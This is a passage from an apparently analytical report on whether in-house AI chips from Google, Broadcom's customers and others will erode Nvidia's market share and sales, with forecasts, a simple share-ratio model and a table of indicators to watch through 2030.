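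Such a law could also increase revenue demand. With more chips free to serve customers, the price of using AI would probably fall and people would use more of it. But cheaper AI means less income per chip, which favours the cheapest hardware.

### If revenue keeps growing

Customers' spending has grown faster than any in-house chip programme could. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. The computing they needed grew far less than revenue, but even a 135% rise in the cost of serving them is faster than the growth of an in-house chip supply that doubles each year. While demand grows this fast, a hyperscaler can use every chip it makes and still need to buy Nvidia's.

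This revenue is much less secure than the chip contracts it supports. Anthropic charges most of its business customers by use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice, as Kahn explains. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue.

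Some companies doubt that they are getting their money's worth from AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about the cost of AI "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so the complaints had not yet stopped customers from spending more.

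Prices are falling as well. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A price cut can raise demand for chips while making them harder to pay for. If a developer cuts its price by 30% and customers use 30% more, it needs 30% more computing but earns 9% less. The developer would then have a strong reason to look for cheaper chips, even if its engineers had ignored them when margins were high.

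Reports about supply now conflict. Nvidia told analysts in November that rents for its chips were rising, but The Information has since reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If the lower rents last, the kind of short-term capacity that Anthropic paid so much for would become cheaper, and owners of Nvidia GPUs would have less reason to buy more.

Even without a shock, the leading laboratories can't keep growing this fast for long. Each year, OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power while the world's total has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and keep up that pace have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027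 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

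## Forecasts of the shift and the signs that it has begun

Most forecasts about in-house chips come from companies that sell or buy AI chips. Forecasts from 2023 and 2024 can now be checked. People who expected in-house chips to sell well were often right, but those who expected this to hurt Nvidia soon were wrong, mainly because nearly everyone underestimated how fast the whole market would grow.

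### What happened to the forecasts of 2023 and 2024

Tesla closed its Dojo project in 2025 and went on buying GPUs, although Byrne had written in 2023 that Dojo was freeing the company from Nvidia. Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023, but Nvidia's GPUs still did most of its inference three years later. Epoch AI's figures show that Nvidia's share of new computing power stayed at about 61% until at least autumn 2025, after Contrary Research argued in 2024 that its monopoly was cracking. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $22.6 billion in the three months to April 2024, according to the company, to $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026.

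Forecasts of in-house chip sales were much more accurate. In December 2024 Tan told investors that three customers would create a $60 billion to $90 billion market for accelerators and networking in Broadcom's fiscal 2027. That looked ambitious, since Broadcom's AI revenue had been about $12 billion in the year just ended. By mid-2026 its custom accelerators alone brought in about $12 billion a quarter. If Broadcom's AI revenue doubles again, it will probably pass the top of Tan's range.

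Forecasters were most wrong about the size of the market. Lisa Su of AMD predicted in December 2023 that accelerator sales would reach $400 billion in 2027. A pessimist who accepted that figure and expected Nvidia to keep only half the market would have forecast Nvidia's 2027 sales at $200 billion. Nvidia now forecasts about $740 billion for almost the same period, although that includes networking and other products.

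Those who predicted that Nvidia would lose market share may just have been early, because a chip that a company began designing in 2023 would only now be reaching data centres in volume.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Nvidia gave its first year-ahead forecast in August 2026. It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the year to January 2028, which would put revenue $100 billion above analysts' expectations, according to Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026). Nvidia raised the figure to 75% in November, and Kress, its chief financial officer, repeated it on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that the board had reinstated Huang as chief executive on 22 November, ten days after he resigned, while its investigation continued.

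Some analysts found Tan's September forecast for Broadcom too cautious (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). "We can ship significantly more," Tan told them, but he was not sure that customers would have data centres ready for the chips.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue grows about 75% in the year to January 2028 | Nvidia, November 2026 | Customers' forecasts and secured supply | Sells the chips |
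| Broadcom's AI revenue doubles in fiscal 2027 and again in fiscal 2028 | Tan, September 2026 | Customers' plans, building sites and secured supply | Sells the chips |
| Microsoft installs more than a million Maia 300s in 2027 | Microsoft, October 2026 | An ambition, qualified with "potentially" | Gains bargaining power |
| TPU sales reach $138 billion in 2028 | An analyst cited by Parekh, October 2026 | Outside estimate | Outside analyst |
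| Google makes more accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028 | An analyst cited by Shilov, July 2026 | Outside estimate, counted in chips | Outside analyst |
| OpenAI installs 10 gigawatts of its own chips by the end of 2029 | OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 | A joint plan | Buyer and seller |
| OpenAI spends about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030 | Huang, August 2026 | What he called a commitment | Sells the chips |

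None of these is a forecast of Nvidia's market share, and their measures differ too much to be combined into one. The $138 billion forecast for TPUs is less than a fifth of what Nvidia expects to sell in the year to January 2028. But at the price Anthropic was to pay for TPUs in finished racks, $138 billion would buy as much rated computing power as $230 billion to $310 billion spent on Nvidia's racks. The forecast therefore implies that Nvidia would lose much more share in computing power than in revenue.

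The table lists OpenAI as a buyer of both kinds of chip, and it reportedly also plans to buy TPUs, on terms not yet known. Parekh recalls that after OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, it made a new deal with Nvidia.

### How growth rates turn into dates

Nvidia's share depends on the ratio between what it sells and what everyone else sells. At a 60% share the ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each year it changes by a simple factor:

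**New ratio = old ratio × (1 + Nvidia's growth) ÷ (1 + everyone else's growth)**

Nvidia's share falls below half when the ratio of its sales to the rest of the market's, measured in computing power, falls below 1. Suppose Nvidia starts with 60% of sales and grows by 75% a year, while the rest of the market grows by 120%. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.19 after one year and 0.95 after two, and Nvidia's share falls to 54% and then 49%. Nvidia's own annual sales of computing power roughly triple over those two years.

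| Nvidia's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Share after one year | Share after two years | Nvidia's sales after two years (now = 1) | Time until share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% | 3.1 | Never |
| 75% | 100% | 57% | 53% | 3.1 | 3.0 years |
| 75% | 120% | 54% | 49% | 3.1 | 1.8 years |
| 75% | 150% | 51% | 42% | 3.1 | 1.1 years |
| 30% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 years |
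| −20% | 0% | 55% | 49% | 0.6 | 1.8 years |

Nvidia's share falls by almost the same amount in the third and last rows, but its sales triple in one and shrink by more than a third in the other. A forecast of share alone is therefore of little use to an investor.

The date also depends heavily on the growth rates. If the rest of the market grows by 150% rather than 100%, Nvidia's share falls to 50% nearly two years sooner. Nobody can forecast the growth of a dozen chip programmes that accurately.

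Comparing Nvidia's revenue growth with its rivals' growth in computing power can give the wrong answer. Nvidia's 75% is growth in revenue. If its chips also give 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the historical rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power it sells grows by about 128%. If rivals' computing power grows by 120%, Nvidia's share would rise slightly, to 61%, instead of falling to 54%. The gain in computing power per dollar may be smaller in 2027 because Nvidia is raising prices to cover the cost of memory.

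The sellers' own forecasts allow a fairer comparison because both are for revenue. Nvidia expects growth of 75% and Broadcom expects 100%. If both companies' chips improve at the same rate per dollar and the rest of the market grows as fast as Broadcom, the second row of the table applies, and Nvidia's share of computing power would fall from 60% to 50% in about three years. That growth rate is a generous assumption for the rest of the market, which also includes AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

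### Nvidia's sales against hyperscalers' capital spending

If hyperscalers were moving their budgets to their own chips, their capital spending should grow faster than their purchases from Nvidia, as it did in the latest quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts total capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion from July to September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew by 71%, so it fell from about 31% of those companies' capital spending to 29%.

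That is a small change, and other reasonable ways of measuring can remove or enlarge it.

| What one measures | Growth over the year |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's hyperscale revenue, on restated figures | 71% |
| Nvidia's hyperscale revenue, against the original figure for 2025 | 98% |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 84% |
| The same, counting only Amazon's cloud division | About 77% |
| The same, using Microsoft's cash spending | About 107% |
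| Equipment only, if buildings rose from 30% to 35% of the total | About 71% |

The correct growth figure is the restated 71%, though the category still includes companies other than these four. The 98% figure is misleading because it compares the new total with the $30.3 billion that Nvidia reported before it restated the category. That comparison makes Nvidia appear to be growing faster than capital spending.

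Leases also distort the capital spending figures in this comparison. Microsoft's capital spending including leases rose about 30% to $45.2 billion, while its cash spending more than doubled to $39.4 billion, as 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports. Capital spending also leaves out much of the computing that hyperscalers rent, such as the GPUs Meta gets from CoreWeave. Meta will also lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas of which it owns only 20%.

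Spending on buildings matters because none of it goes to chip designers. In the quarter, Google spent about 35% of its technical investment on data centres and 65% on servers and networking. Axios' *AI's compute wars* notes that hyperscalers' spending also covers power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. If the four companies' spending on buildings rose from 30% to 35% of the total over the year, their spending on equipment grew by 71%, as fast as Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers.

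Higher memory prices raise capital spending without adding any chips. Suppose memory for ordinary servers made up $10 of every $100 a company spent last year, and its price has since doubled. The company now spends $110 for the same machines, and Nvidia gets none of the extra $10. According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆涵之, 2026), about three quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, including higher memory and storage costs. The effect may soon reverse, because once Nvidia's own price increases take hold, its revenue will grow faster than the number of chips it delivers.

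The comparison also omits Google's sales of TPUs to outsiders, because Google treats those chips as inventory rather than capital spending. The test gives at most weak evidence that in-house chips are taking a growing share of hyperscalers' budgets. A gap of this size for several quarters in a row would be stronger evidence.

The same comparison raises a question about Nvidia's outlook. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than the $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. If hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia grew at that rate, its other data-centre customers would have to buy about 120% more for its data-centre sales to grow by 75%. That is possible, since they nearly tripled their purchases over the past year. Otherwise, for sales to grow by 75%, hyperscalers would have to spend a larger share of their budgets on Nvidia's products,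 which is the opposite of what the displacement view predicts.

### When Nvidia's share could fall

Nvidia's share of new computing power is likely to fall by at least five percentage points in 2027 or 2028. A smaller fall might not be real, since errors of two or three points are normal in Epoch AI's estimates. The share will probably drop below half between 2028 and 2032, with the end of 2029 as a reasonable central guess. These dates assume that Nvidia still had about 60% at the end of 2026.

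This will happen only if Nvidia's rivals keep growing faster than it does and TSMC gives them a larger share of its new packaging capacity. Data centre delays could push the date back, as Tan's caution suggests. A failed generation of TPUs could also do so, because no other in-house programme is large enough to make up the shortfall.

Nvidia's share of revenue would take much longer to fall that far because it starts from 77%. If Nvidia's revenue grew by 75% a year and its rivals' by 120%, its share would stay above half for more than five years. In 2030, Nvidia could therefore have a minority of the market by one measure and a large majority by revenue.

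### When Nvidia's sales could fall

Nvidia's annual sales are unlikely to fall before the fiscal year that begins in February 2028. Nvidia has more demand than it can meet, and customers have already contracted for much of the capacity that cloud companies are building. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Kress's estimate that the cloud industry's backlog of signed contracts had reached $2.5 trillion, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier.

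After that, Nvidia's sales could fall in any year when AI spending stalls, and at least one such year by 2032 is quite likely. In-house chips alone would probably not make sales fall. If Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 54% in a year, the market would need to grow by only about 10% to keep its sales from falling. Nvidia's annual revenue last fell in the year to January 2020, by 7%, after cryptocurrency miners stopped buying its graphics cards and some data-centre customers paused their orders.

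Hyperscalers have less room to keep raising their spending than a year ago. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell by 70%, to $62 billion, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. They can borrow, but lenders and shareholders may want to see profits first. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after it reported results in October, according to Parekh, although its cloud revenue had doubled.

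Existing contracts would soften a slump at first. By the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, on top of $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. But some of that money is for energy, and some is presumably for parts of its own TPUs. In a slump, a company would keep paying for what it had already ordered and cut what it had not yet ordered, which for Google could well be Nvidia's GPUs.

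### When a hyperscaler could stop buying

Google is the most likely to be the first to stop buying Nvidia chips for its own work. It could do so between 2029 and 2032 if its needs grow only slightly faster than the industry's supply of other inputs allows and TPU production keeps growing faster than those needs. For example, if TPUs provide 75% of the capacity Google adds now, its needs grow by 50% a year and its TPU supply grows by 60%, Google will need no outside chips in the fifth year. Selling TPUs to Oracle or Meta delays that date.

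A complete stop to Nvidia purchases is much less likely and may never come, because Google would also have to stop offering new Nvidia chips to its cloud customers. Amazon can't stop before the middle of 2028 if it installs the 2 million GPUs it has agreed to take. Microsoft and Meta probably won't stop before the mid-2030s, since neither has shown that it can train a leading language model on its own chips. A severe slump could lead any of the four to pause purchases much sooner, but a company that pauses for a year may start buying again.

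### Where the signs would appear

| Possible change | Sign to look for | Where to find it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling share | Nvidia supplies under 55% of new computing power for two quarters | Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* | 61% in July to September 2025 |
| Falling share | Capital spending outgrows Nvidia's hyperscale revenue for four quarters | Nvidia's and the hyperscalers' quarterly results | 84% against 71% in the latest quarter |
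| Falling share | Broadcom's custom-accelerator revenue passes 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Both companies' quarterly results | About 11% |
| Falling sales | Hyperscalers plan flat or lower capital spending | Their earnings calls, especially in January and February | They expect to spend more in 2027 |
| Falling sales | The backlog of cloud contracts shrinks | Cloud companies' quarterly filings | About $2.5 trillion and rising |
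| Falling sales | Rents for GPUs fall for several months | Rental price trackers and the trade press | Reports conflict |
| A hyperscaler stops buying | It does not offer Nvidia's next generation to cloud customers | Cloud product announcements | Google and Microsoft already run Vera Rubin |
| A hyperscaler stops buying | It serves its own models only on its own chips | Earnings calls and technical papers | Google said in July that it used both |

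Several of these signs can be false alarms. On Nvidia's original figures, its hyperscale revenue fell by 8% in the quarter to April 2025, then rose by 36% in the next. Blackwood lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as the clouds where Vera Rubin racks were running in October 2026. Amazon is not on the list, yet it has one of the largest known orders for Nvidia GPUs. New orders can also fall while the backlog grows. Microsoft's backlog rose by 73% over the year to $677 billion, although its new commercial orders in the quarter were worth 12% less than a year earlier, when it had signed an unusually large Azure contract.
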